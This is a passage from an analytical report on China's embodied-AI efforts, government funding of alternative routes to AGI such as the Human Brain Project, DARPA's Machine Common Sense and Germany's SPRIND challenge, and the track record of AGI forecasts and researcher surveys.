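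Most officials may want only more useful robots. *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), lists five things that China's leaders could get from the technology: economic growth, help with an ageing population, military strength, export power and AGI. The first two come from a report co-written by a government research institute, in which robots would replace people as the most flexible workers on a production line. The report also mentions AGI as a further ambition, but *Embodied AI* attributes interest in AGI mainly to "some key Chinese thought leaders".

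Officials have also set themselves targets that they could meet without AI that learns anything general. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the 90% target and adds a target of 250 billion yuan for the size of the local AI industry.

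Spending is harder to compare, but the known sums favour language models. Beijing has a 15-year, 100-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, or a little under $1 billion a year. Shanghai's fund for embodied AI opened with about $77 million. In early 2025 Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan over three years to cloud and AI hardware, or about $17.5 billion a year. Some of that will serve ordinary cloud customers, and Beijing's fund isn't the only public money for robots. But embodiment seems unlikely to be China's main bet when one company plans to spend about 18 times as much a year as Beijing's fund.

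### A movement from below

Qian has a different explanation of why so many Chinese scientists talk about embodied AGI. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and describes embodied AGI as a bottom-up movement, shaped by a shortage of compute, that has gradually gained influence with the leadership.

These scientists share a theory of self-improvement that differs from the American one. In the Chinese version, a model that handles text, images and sound uses a world model to predict what an action will do, and a robot then carries out the action. The difference between the prediction and the result becomes a training signal, and the improved model tries again. Each cycle happens in the physical world, so it is much slower than an experiment on a computer.

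The scientists then present this research in terms that officials like. State-backed laboratories justify work on AGI by citing the government's "AI+" programme for spreading AI through the economy, and academics write reports on how AGI would help factories. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping. Qian points out that the Five-Year Plan's list of technologies closely follows phrases that scientists had used in earlier speeches. The scientists may have influenced the plan, though officials and scientists in the same field would probably share some vocabulary anyway.

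A detail of the plan supports her. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of experts' comments, the translator Ben Murphy notes that leading companies will get "greater autonomy" in choosing technical routes on state-funded projects. A government with a firm view about which route leads to AGI would be unlikely to leave that choice to companies. CSET is right that China has many bets, but they look less like a central design than like many people finding projects the state was willing to fund.

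Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts even less emphasis on AGI. It accepts that a few leaders talk about AGI, but says Chinese developers are mainly competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Of these, efficiency matters most to the choice of route, because it lets a company with few chips stay with language models.

Several techniques save compute. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion of them for each token takes one twenty-fifth as much compute to train as one that uses them all. Sparse attention saves compute on long texts. An ordinary transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so 100,000 tokens require about 5 billion comparisons. If the model selects 2,000 earlier tokens for each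 new one and compares only those, it needs about 200 million, plus some work to select them. Quantisation stores numbers less precisely, and going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory a model needs.

According to Brookings, such methods helped DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly match the best American models of its time on difficult reasoning tasks, probably with far less compute. Some of that performance may have come from distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all complained of this. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of the result, since the Chinese laboratories publish real innovations. But a company that depended on distillation would have trouble getting ahead of the models it learnt from, and would stall if they stopped improving.

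### Five companies

Chinese companies talk about several routes to general AI, but their work differs less than their statements do. The table is based on Qian, with some details from Brookings and ChinaTalk.

| Company | What its leaders say about AGI | What it mainly works on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | It is the company's "destination", by way of maths and code, multimodal models and language | Efficient language models |
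| Alibaba | AI will surpass people by learning from the physical world | Qwen language models and cloud computing, with a model for robots |
| Z.ai | A "brain" with hands and feet will learn from its own actions | Coding agents, with some early work on physical AI |
| MiniMax | AGI has to be multimodal | Multimodal models and coding agents |
| ByteDance | World models are one pathway to it | The Doubao assistant, with large investments in world models |

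DeepSeek is the easiest to classify. It says it wants AGI, it works on language models, and Qian finds no clear interest in robots. In early 2025 it had no outside investors because its parent company, High-Flyer, paid for everything. DeepSeek chose the same route as its American rivals, even though this funding should have made it more patient than most.

At Alibaba, chief executive Wu Yongming argues that an AI can't keep improving on static data, because such data contain only what people have already expressed. He says contact with the physical world would supply new data and feedback, and the AI would eventually improve its own training and design. This is close to David Silver's argument for learning from experience. Wu also argues that AGI, which he defines as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities, would create the largest industry in the world, because wages make up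 half of the world's GDP. Alibaba has released RynnBrain, a model for controlling robots, but most of the money it has announced is for data centres, which suggests that embodied AI is a fairly small hedge for the company.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has the widest gap between what it says and what it does. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, gave one of the clearest descriptions of the loop in which a robot acts and the model learns from what happens, but he gave it shortly before the company went public, when an ambitious story was useful. Coding agents remain central to the company's work, and it has only begun investing in physical AI.

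MiniMax may be closest to the American approach, although other Chinese companies see it as purely commercial. In February 2026 it claimed that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code, but it did not present this as a step towards self-improvement. The figure covers code, not research. If writing code took a quarter of an engineer's time, and AI did 80% of that work without needing any human time, the engineer would save a fifth of the working day and get 25% more done. That is a useful gain, but it is far from a system that builds its own successor.

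A state-backed laboratory, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, has gone further in the same direction. It says that its system feeds records of agents using tools back into training, and that the system discovered over 100 new neural network architectures in two days. A program can easily generate new architectures, so the number matters less than whether any of them beats a transformer at scale. But the project shows that the Chinese state is also funding automated AI research, whether or not officials would call it a route to AGI.

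ByteDance and Tencent have invested more than most in world models. ByteDance's best-known recent product, however, is a phone made with ZTE on which the Doubao assistant can operate apps by itself. Phones of this kind have had trouble getting access to WeChat, a problem that world models will not solve.

The five companies' work on robots and world models is mostly an addition to a language model, so a stall in language model progress would hurt them about as much as it would hurt OpenAI. Caixin's commentary *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) claims that leading figures in academia and industry are "quietly abandoning the scaling laws of the past", but Alibaba's spending is hard to reconcile with that.

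### Four reasons to build robots anyway

The shortage of chips is the reason Western observers mention most. When Brookings published its article, four American technology companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. That is an average of about $160 billion each, roughly nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. American export controls also keep the best chips out of China. As in the earlier example of the two laboratories, an organisation with little compute may sensibly choose a route that it thinks is less likely to work.

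The chip shortage explains the spread of the embodied approach better than its origin. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua began studying embodied AI in the 1980s. Zhu returned from the United States in September 2020 to found BIGAI, according to an institute brochure, two years before the sweeping American chip controls. Both men seem to have believed in their approach before chips were scarce. The shortage also affects robots, since they need advanced chips to train and run their models, and Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer count this among China's weaknesses.

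The Chinese government has also made the shortage worse by choice. When the US relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese officials limited imports to protect domestic chipmakers. A government that thought AGI was a few years away and that compute would decide who built it would probably have bought every chip it could.

Manufacturing is a better reason. China had more than 140 makers of humanoid robots in 2025, and they released over 330 models, according to industry ministry figures reported by 王 and 张 (2026). Suppliers of motors, batteries and laser sensors are nearby, though China still imports many force and torque sensors. But mass production has been difficult. Chen Jianyu, who founded a robot company in Beijing, said some of its robots moved abnormally because workers had spread the glue unevenly in the motors.

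The factories could also give China an advantage in data. If Beijing's 10,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would log 20 million hours, about 74 times what the American company Generalist had collected by late 2025. These would be recordings of real robots, so Sergey Levine's objection to substitutes wouldn't apply. But a robot that fits the same car door all day soon stops producing new data. The recordings would also belong to many companies, and 王 and 张 list "data silos" among the industry's main problems. Some executives have asked the government to open up data held by state companies.

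China's ageing workforce is probably its most durable reason to invest in robots. Robots could take over dangerous jobs that few people want, and help to look after the elderly. The need will grow for decades whatever happens to language models, and it doesn't depend on slogans or scientific fashion. However, it is a reason to build robots for particular jobs, such as lifting a patient or working beside a furnace. Once robots did those jobs well enough, nobody concerned with the labour shortage would need to pay for a general intelligence.

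### Zhu's case for machines with values

Zhu's reason is the only one of the four that is directly about AGI, and it is partly political. He thinks a general AI has to handle unlimited tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance, and to set tasks for itself. In people, he says, values decide which tasks are worth setting, so a general AI must be "value-driven", whereas today's models are "data-driven". He compares the achievements of China's language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

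Zhu's second argument is about trust. People trust a system if it is competent and shares their values, and Zhu regards shared values as the core of trust between people. Developers who correct a language model's answers can't be sure the corrections will carry over to new questions. If values were an explicit part of the system, its builders could choose them at the start. He adds that this matters for any system used in important parts of the economy.

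A machine built around the Communist Party's values would ease the censors' worries about language models, and it might also reinforce the official ideology, "potentially forever", as Hannas and colleagues put it. The claim about ideology is CSET's interpretation, but Zhu does have official backing. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University created a state key laboratory for general AI with Zhu in charge, and in 2024 the city government mentioned his virtual child, Tongtong, in its annual work report.

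Zhu's argument has a weakness that should worry censors, because a machine that sets its own tasks may be harder to control than one that waits for instructions, even if its builders chose its values carefully. The machine would have to decide for itself what a broad rule such as "keep the group safe" means. Nobody has shown that builders can specify values more reliably than they can train them into a language model.

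The Party has other ways of controlling language models. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but had to wait months for new regulations and a licence before offering it to the general public. This process was slow, but it worked well enough for the government to keep promoting such models. If controllability mattered most to Beijing, it would be holding language models back and giving Zhu much more money. It seems to treat his institute as a prestigious project worth having in case he is right.

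Manufacturing and ageing probably explain most of the spending on robots, while the chip shortage makes the embodied approach more attractive to scientists and companies. Zhu's argument may explain BIGAI's support, but little of what happens in Shenzhen or Hefei.

### If language models stalled

China would almost certainly go on funding embodied AI for industry. Embodied AI is in a national plan that runs to 2030, provinces have built local programmes around it, and the main reasons for funding it don't depend on AGI. The programme probably has about a 90% chance of surviving a stall in some substantial form. The main risks are financial. Many local governments are deep in debt, and Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer warn that provinces could duplicate each other's work, as they did with electric cars. That competition wasted a lot of money but eventually produced a world-leading industry.

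A costly programme aimed at AGI itself, assumed here to need at least $5 billion a year for a decade, is much less likely. The leadership would first have to decide that AGI was still worth pursuing (perhaps a 40% chance), which might be difficult just after the most promising route had failed. It would then have to choose embodiment over brain-inspired AI or further attempts to repair language models (perhaps 50%), and keep paying through years of slow progress (perhaps 60%). Multiplying these guesses gives 12%, and even if any one of the three steps were certain, the result would be no higher than 30%.

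Dependence on language models further weakens embodied AI's prospects. In its 2023 guidance on humanoids, the industry ministry asked for a robot "brain" based on large AI models, and UBTech's factory robots use a reasoning model based on DeepSeek's R1. If language models stopped improving, the robots built on them would lose one of their main sources of progress, so embodied AI is a weaker hedge than one might expect from the number of companies working on it.

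China would still have an advantage if someone found a learning method that needed many robots. It would have the factories, thousands of machines already at work, and engineers from the eight leading universities that plan to offer degrees in embodied intelligence. An American laboratory that had the method would need years to build all that. This is the strongest version of CSET's argument, and it holds even if nobody in Beijing planned for AGI.

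A change of policy would be fairly easy to recognise. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a radical concentration of resources together with a change of tone in public statements. For the embodied route, the clearest sign would be a national laboratory with access to recordings from every state-owned factory and a budget for making robots learn new skills continually, including ones their owners have no use for.

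Most of what China is doing now already has funding, so "fallback" is the wrong word for it. Embodied learning is BIGAI's main bet and a hedge for Alibaba. For the officials who pay for many of the robots, it is industrial policy, and it would become a fallback only if they later decided to use those robots to pursue AGI.

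## Other governments and public funders

Governments outside China already fund research on brains, robots and new ways of learning, though mostly in sums that are tiny for a large AI company. To make one of these routes a serious fallback, a government would have to spend far more, for a decade or longer. Two finished programmes, one European and one American, suggest that governments can sustain funding but have trouble sticking to an aim.

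### The Human Brain Project

The EU launched the Human Brain Project in October 2013 and promised it €1 billion. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review for the European Commission, points out that the grant proposal aimed both to build a computing infrastructure for brain researchers and "ultimately" to "emulate the computational capabilities of the brain".

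The budget was far too small for the second aim. Schons's optimistic estimate of the cost of emulating a mouse is roughly a billion euros. But Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who wasn't involved, doubts that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, applicants for this kind of funding have a strong incentive to promise something they can't deliver.

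Within a year, Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter to the Commission, and the number later grew to several hundred. A mediation committee told the project to choose concrete objectives it could reach in the time available and to bring back cognitive research. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the executive committee with a larger one.

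After that, the project concentrated on its first aim. It built six platforms and joined them into EBRAINS, a shared collection of brain data, models and computing tools. Its researchers also mapped about 200 brain regions in detail and built personalised brain models. A French trial with 356 epilepsy patients is testing these models as a guide to surgery. The project never simulated a whole human brain, and Yves Frégnac, one of its members, said he saw only "bits of the brain".

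Pipa and colleagues are much more positive. They report that the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, but the targets it beat most clearly were for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it. A project can do well on those targets without getting any closer to an emulation.

The project received €607 million in total, or about €61 million a year. Scientific American puts the EU's share at €406 million, while Pipa and colleagues describe the whole sum as EU funding. Funding continued through a revolt, a change of aim and several changes of management, which few private investors would have tolerated. In March 2023 the Commission rejected a €38 million application to keep EBRAINS running, but it reopened the call and granted that sum for 2024 to 2026. Per year, the grant is about a fifth of the project's earlier budget, and all of it is for the infrastructure.

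### DARPA's attempt at an artificial infant

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, started its Machine Common Sense programme in 2019. Part of it was a version of the child-like learner. Dave Gunning, who then ran it, told Defense One (*DARPA wants AI with common sense*, 2018) that the lack of common sense was one of the biggest barriers between narrow AI and "more-general AI".

The programme borrowed its tests from psychology. Babies look surprised when an event breaks their expectations, so researchers can find out what babies expect by showing them impossible events. Gunning (2018) explains in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* that infants expect objects to hold together, to move along continuous paths, and to start moving only when something touches them. DARPA wanted each AI model to watch similar scenes and output a measure of its surprise. A natural measure is −log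 p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Language models' loss uses the same formula. If a model gives a 90% chance to a ball rolling out from behind a screen and 1% to the ball vanishing, its surprise is 0.1 if the ball rolls out and 4.6 if it vanishes.

Harder tests required the model to learn about a new object or solve a problem. In one, an object rolled behind a screen and didn't come out, and the examiners asked the model to find it. A model that went behind the screen to look had presumably kept track of the object while it was hidden.

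DARPA's 2018 call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)*, expected models to have the cognitive abilities of an 18-month-old after four years, but its fourth-year targets only required a model to match children on 80% of the milestones for prediction and 50% of those for problem-solving. Missing a target would not automatically end a team's funding, which is a sensible rule for research this uncertain. The four-year deadline was less sensible because it allowed very few attempts at designing such a model. The plan also made no provision for developing a successful model beyond the 18-month level.

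By June 2022 the agency was reporting progress mainly in robotics. DARPA (2022) announced that systems trained only in simulation had improved robots' performance. One four-legged robot could keep its balance while people threw weights onto its back. Howard Shrobe, who had taken over from Gunning, told Popular Science (*Why DARPA wants its robots to think like kids*) that the ultimate goal was to train machines much as the military trains soldiers. He imagined a robot technician that could read a repair manual and make the repair, though the magazine noted that this was still a long way off.

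*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) reports that Joshua Tenenbaum, who led one of the main projects, concluded that people start life with "more content than we thought". If he is right, designers of a child-like learner have to build more into it before it can start learning.

The other half of the programme was meant to acquire common sense by reading the Web, but language models overtook it almost immediately. DARPA set a target of 80% on five sets of questions by the fourth year. Only one set was ready when the call for proposals came out on 19 October 2018, and eight days earlier Google researchers had published BERT, a language model that scored about 86% on it. The question writers made harder sets, and later models learnt to answer those too. An agency that funds a slow route risks having a faster one pass its tests first, and it then has to explain why the slow route is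 still worth funding.

The US Army's research office funded a second project inspired by childhood development, now also finished. ARO MURI's *Project Overview & Accomplishments* describes the project's tests, which stood in for the battlefield, as "adversarial scavenger hunts" for a robot.

### Why the money stays and the aim moves

In both programmes, the work that continued was useful to somebody before the final goal was reached. Laboratories wanted EBRAINS, hospitals wanted better epilepsy surgery, and the military wanted robots that could stay upright. Such by-products keep a programme funded, but they also give managers a respectable reason to stop pursuing the original goal.

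Size also helps protect a project's funding while making the project harder to coordinate. The Human Brain Project involved 155 institutions in 19 countries. All had a reason to defend its budget, but few had a reason to give up their own research for a common plan. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, complained that the project had no list of reasonable questions to address, and that "the 'goal' was to understand the brain".

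A government could avoid some of this by paying for one difficult step that is useful in itself and easy to check, such as a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain. Even at twice Schons's higher estimate, the diagram would cost about as much as the Human Brain Project did. Medical researchers would want it, and nobody could falsely claim to have finished it.

If progress in language models stalls, governments as well as investors might become less interested in AGI. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes one in which progress levels off. Private funding dries up, companies concentrate on products, and officials decide that AI won't give anyone a decisive military advantage. Europe nearly catches up by using open models, and no government pays for a different route to AGI. The scenario has progress levelling off by late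 2026, which hasn't happened, but the motives it describes are believable.

### What governments are funding now

The programmes below are the closest each government comes to funding another route. Germany has its own row because its programme is national, although it accepts teams from across Europe.

| Government | Programme | Money | Aim | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | BRAIN Initiative | $321 million in fiscal 2025 | Understand brain circuits and treat disorders | Planned to run until 2026 |
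| European Union | EBRAINS 2.0 | €38 million | Shared tools for brain research | Grant ends in 2026 |
| Germany | Next Frontier AI Challenge | €125 million over two years | New approaches to AI | Ten teams at work since July 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Check AI systems' actions against mathematical models of the world | Began in 2024 |
| Japan | Moonshot Goal 3 | Part of a fund that started at about ¥100 billion | Robots that learn by themselves and work alongside people by 2050 | Began in 2020, for up to ten years |
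| South Korea | K-Humanoid Alliance | Over ₩1 trillion by 2030, public and private | A shared AI model for humanoids | Model due in 2028 |

Only the German programme is explicitly looking for a replacement for today's methods. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, tells applicants to leapfrog to the next architecture rather than try to catch up with OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* (2026). To qualify, a team had to promise a tenfold improvement in something essential, such as data efficiency, energy use or the ability to learn continually. SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) lists world models for robots, embodied AI and continual learning among the winners' approaches. One team trains models on the parameters of other neural networks instead of text.

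Each team receives up to €3 million. Up to six will then get another €8 million, and up to three of those a further €15.5 million. The winners will have received €26.5 million each by autumn 2028, about 3% of what AMI Labs has already raised. SPRIND will also help them look for up to €1 billion each from public and private investors. This is a good way to test ten cheap ideas but a poor way to test brain emulation or a child-like learner, since neither could show much after two years. The tenfold rule also doesn't require any connection to AGI, so a team could satisfy it by analysing sensor readings with a tenth of the energy.

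Germany is nevertheless spending about €62 million a year on the search, slightly more than the Human Brain Project received annually. Its reason is similar to that of the laboratory with little compute in the earlier example. Europe has no company among the leaders in language models, so it has less to lose by trying something else.

Japan's programme has the most distant target date, 2050. Its stated aims include robots that adapt to their surroundings and "evolve" in intelligence, which is close to embodied AGI. South Korea's alliance is mostly industrial policy. The British programme is about safety, and the system whose actions it checked could well be a language model.

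### One national project, or an international one

Some Americans want the government to build AGI itself, or at least to direct the companies that do. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI, with long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission didn't name a technical route, but its choice of contractors suggests scaling. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that if such a project spent the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak, it would have roughly $240 billion a year and could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's.

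A project like this would probably narrow the range of approaches. If five laboratories decide independently, and each has a 30% chance of seriously funding some unusual idea, the chance that at least one will is 83%. If they merged under one director with the same tastes, the chance would fall to 30%. Real laboratories copy each other, so the loss would be smaller, but a researcher whose idea the director rejected would have nowhere else to take it. The project would also compete with neolabs for chips and staff.

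The original Manhattan Project did the opposite, pursuing several ways of producing bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. At Los Alamos, most of the early work on a plutonium bomb went into a gun-type design, while a smaller group studied implosion. In 1944, measurements showed that the gun design would fail with plutonium from reactors. The laboratory reorganised around implosion and tested a bomb a year later. This is a strong historical case for hedging, but advocates of an AGI project seldom mention it. Reserving 1% of a $240 billion annual budget for other routes would give them $2.4 billion a year, 24 times the average yearly sum that Astera has promised for brain-inspired AGI. Congress would have to protect that share by law, since a director in a race would be tempted to spend it on more chips.

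Proposals for an international project cover its governance in much more detail than its route to AGI. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations proposed a "CERN for AI", which would combine its own laboratories with grants for riskier outside research. That structure could support several routes, but the proposal doesn't specify one. The European Commission has also compared its planned AI gigafactories to CERN. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips and would be most useful for training large models. A stricter proposal from 2023 would give one international body the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, so no one else could legally pursue a route that the body neglected.

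### Who would pay for a costly fallback

The ranking below is a judgement. It assumes that language models have stalled and that a fallback would cost at least $5 billion a year for a decade, the same threshold as for China.

1. **United States.** It could find the money most easily, since $5 billion is under 1% of its defence budget, and it would worry about China getting there first. However, it is used to private companies paying for AI and would probably help them repair language models. If the chance that it still wanted AGI was 50%, that it chose a different route 20%, and that it kept paying 60%, the result would be 6%, half the figure for China.
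2. **The EU, with Germany.** Europe has a large enough economy and the clearest motive to leave a route on which it is behind. But many governments would have to agree on one approach, and the Human Brain Project showed how easily a shared programme turns into a collection of local ones.
3. **Japan.** An ageing population and a strong robotics industry give it a lasting reason to fund embodied learning. The cost would be about ¥750 billion a year at ¥150 to the dollar, several times the fund with which the whole Moonshot programme began, and useful robots might satisfy the government long before AGI.
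4. **South Korea.** It has chips, factories and a similar ageing problem, but a smaller economy. It would be more likely to join someone else's project, or to sell it parts.
5. **United Kingdom.** It has excellent neuroscience and AI research, and its Advanced Research and Invention Agency is free to take unusual risks. That agency started with £800 million for several years, so one year of this fallback would cost more than four times its entire initial budget.

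An international project would come last, because it would need an agreement before it had any money. For a hedge costing tens of millions a year, the order would be different, and Germany would come first because it already funds one.

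## What the forecasts say, and how earlier ones did

Most forecasts about AGI give a date. A forecast about routes has to name the method that will produce AGI, the people who will try it, or both, which makes it harder to score. *Through a Glass Darkly*, in Asterisk, grades an old survey of experts on when AI would reach various milestones, and finds it "hard and subjective" to fix the year of an achievement. Scoring a route forecast also means deciding which ingredient deserves the credit. AGI hasn't arrived by any agreed test, so for now we can check only who tried what and how far each method has got.

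Forecasters can count projects, track funding and staffing, ask experts, put questions on a public platform, or split the forecast into conditional steps, but each method misses something.

### Counting projects

Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list every active AGI project in the world and found 45. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched more widely and found 72. Both surveys come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. Neither survey was meant to predict which project would succeed, and their lists are useful for forecasting only if the eventual builder is likely to be on them.

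Only two of the 72 projects, OpenAI and DeepMind, were running leading general models in 2026. A generous count of the projects that still mattered comes to nine. It adds the research groups of Baidu, Tencent, Microsoft and Facebook, whose parent companies still spend heavily on general AI; Vicarious, whose cofounder Dileep George now leads Astera's brain-inspired effort; and two projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which later built SpikingBrain. Others might count differently, but all nine were already on the 2017 list, so none of them came from the 39 projects that were new in 2020. The nine make up 20% of the 2017 list and 12.5% of the 2020 list.

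The lists also show how quickly small projects disappear. Twelve of the original 45, or 27%, were inactive three years later, often because the professor in charge had retired or moved on. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found 25 projects that the first survey had overlooked, of which only one, or 4%, had become inactive. The lower rate suggests that they missed many dead projects, though some of the 25 were young companies that had had less time to fail. Fitzgerald's team nevertheless thinks that its revised total of 70 for 2017 is about right, because web profiles usually stay online after a project ends.

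The more serious omissions came from the rule for inclusion. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. They explained that deep learning would otherwise have dominated the results and produced the "unremarkable finding" that there was a lot of it. In hindsight, the prevalence of deep learning was the most important thing to know about the field. The rule excluded Google Brain as "not sufficiently focused on AGI", although its researchers had helped to invent the transformer three years earlier.

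Other important actors were founded too late to be included: Anthropic in 2021, and xAI and DeepSeek in 2023. Zhu Songchun founded BIGAI in September 2020, just as the main data collection ended. A survey of existing projects can't list companies that don't exist yet, so forecasters who rely on one should reserve a large share of the probability for newcomers.

The count by country only partly matches the situation in 2026. The United States led 32 of the 72 projects, which fits its position today. China led five: Baidu's and Tencent's laboratories, two at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The list didn't include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax or ByteDance, the five companies that best represent Chinese work on general AI in 2026. American partners were involved in six of the nine projects with a Chinese connection, so Fitzgerald and colleagues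 reasonably saw no intense competition over AGI between the two countries, but that finding didn't hold up over the next six years.

It was also misleading about methods, because a forecaster who gave every project equal weight would have rated cognitive architectures far too highly. In these systems, programmers design separate parts for memory, reasoning and learning and make them work together. At least seven of the 72 projects were of this kind, including Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog, and some had run for decades. None is near the frontier now, though designers of language-model agents have borrowed parts of the idea, such as a separate long-term memory.

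### Following money and staff

Size was a better guide. Fitzgerald and colleagues named four projects as the largest: OpenAI, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, a Swiss brain simulation that Henry Markram also started. OpenAI and DeepMind now lead the field, and none of the 68 smaller projects does. The two brain projects have ended without simulating a human brain, so Markram's forecast that this would take a decade was wrong. Their funding showed that someone would make a serious attempt, but not that it would succeed.

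FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* uses similar evidence to look ahead. The forecasting company published it in August 2026 and has updated it since. It covers six neolabs, including two that build on language models. Reflection AI makes models that anyone can download, and Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean left Google to start that month, wants to automate research. FutureSearch forecast each laboratory's compute, capital and senior hires, and the date of its first "frontier model":

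| Laboratory | Median date of first frontier model | 10th to 90th percentile | Median capital raised by end of 2028 | Median compute at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | $12.5 billion | 0.29 GW |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | $7.6 billion | 0.12 GW |
| Thinking Machines Lab | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | $8.8 billion | 0.9 GW |
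| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | $4.5 billion | 0.16 GW |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | $6.5 billion | 0.21 GW |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | $2.6 billion | 0.028 GW |

The compute figures are in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. For comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards about ten.

A laboratory that releases its models counts as having a frontier model if one of them ranks in the top five on a recognised index. If it keeps its models private, as Safe Superintelligence does, press reports and independent experts must credibly establish that it has one. The score needed to qualify rises as the leading models improve. Reflection AI's first open model scored 30 on one such index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, when fifth place required 54.

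The forecasters started from known facts and then used judgement. For Ineffable, FutureSearch started with the $1.1 billion already raised. Its forecast for the total raised by the end of 2028 has a 25th percentile of $1.15 billion, a median of $4.5 billion and a 90th percentile of $15 billion, so it gives the company about a one in four chance of raising almost nothing more. FutureSearch lowered these estimates slightly because a larger company might buy Ineffable early, or suppliers might fund it with computing credits, which don't count as capital.

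These dates forecast when each company will have a top-five model on an index of text models, not when its route will reach AGI. A top-five model needn't be an AGI, and AMI's world models wouldn't appear on the index. FutureSearch admits this, and expects that if AMI succeeds, the first sign will appear somewhere other than the index. AMI could therefore meet the June 2039 date by giving up on world models and training a good language model, or succeed with world models and never meet it. The forecast is much more informative about Reflection AI, which is trying to build the kind of model the index ranks.

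Staff numbers can also be misleading. Safe Superintelligence has about 50 people, and the median forecast is that by August 2027 it will have only three senior people from the three leading laboratories, compared with 14 at Reflection AI. Safe Superintelligence still has the earliest median date because FutureSearch gives more weight to its money and its access to Nvidia's next chips.

FutureSearch concludes that neolab investors don't believe in recursive self-improvement and are betting that language models will level off. That doesn't follow, since investors can sell at a profit long before anyone builds AGI, as the first backers of World Labs did. Its main prediction, that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any neolab has "anything serious", is more plausible. But FutureSearch expects superhuman capabilities around 2031, which is also its median date for Safe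 Superintelligence to have a frontier model, so by its own figures one neolab might have one in time.

### What researchers said about scaling

Sceptics of language models most often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

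Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodiment, so the 76% may also come from only part of the sample. The survey ran sometime between summer 2024, when the panel behind it began work, and March 2025, when the panel published its report. OpenAI released its first reasoning model during that period, so some respondents may have answered before seeing one.

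The question covers only whether scaling would work, not whether companies would keep paying for it or which route would succeed first. A respondent who gave scaling a 30% chance and every other route 5% would have ticked "unlikely" even though they thought scaling was by far the most likely route to work.

"Current approaches" is also ambiguous. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new in 2024 and is now part of every leading model. If that counts as a new approach, the 76% could be right even if OpenAI reaches AGI with a descendant of ChatGPT.

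According to The Decoder, the panel thought models lacked long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and contact with the physical world. Models have since improved greatly at some of these. By METR's measurements, Anthropic's models went between 2024 and 2026 from software tasks that take a person a few minutes to ones that take many hours, which are hard to do without some planning. Demis Hassabis says continual learning is still missing. A survey today might well give a lower figure than 76%, but this progress doesn't refute the old one, because the remaining items may be the hard ones.

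Among those who answered AAAI's question on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic. That now looks doubtful, because the models that did so well at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad worked in ordinary language, without a separate logic program. On embodiment, 75% agreed that it was important for the future of AI research, which is a much weaker claim than saying that AGI needs a body. Only 35%, or roughly 50 people, called artificial evolution a promising route to embodied AI.

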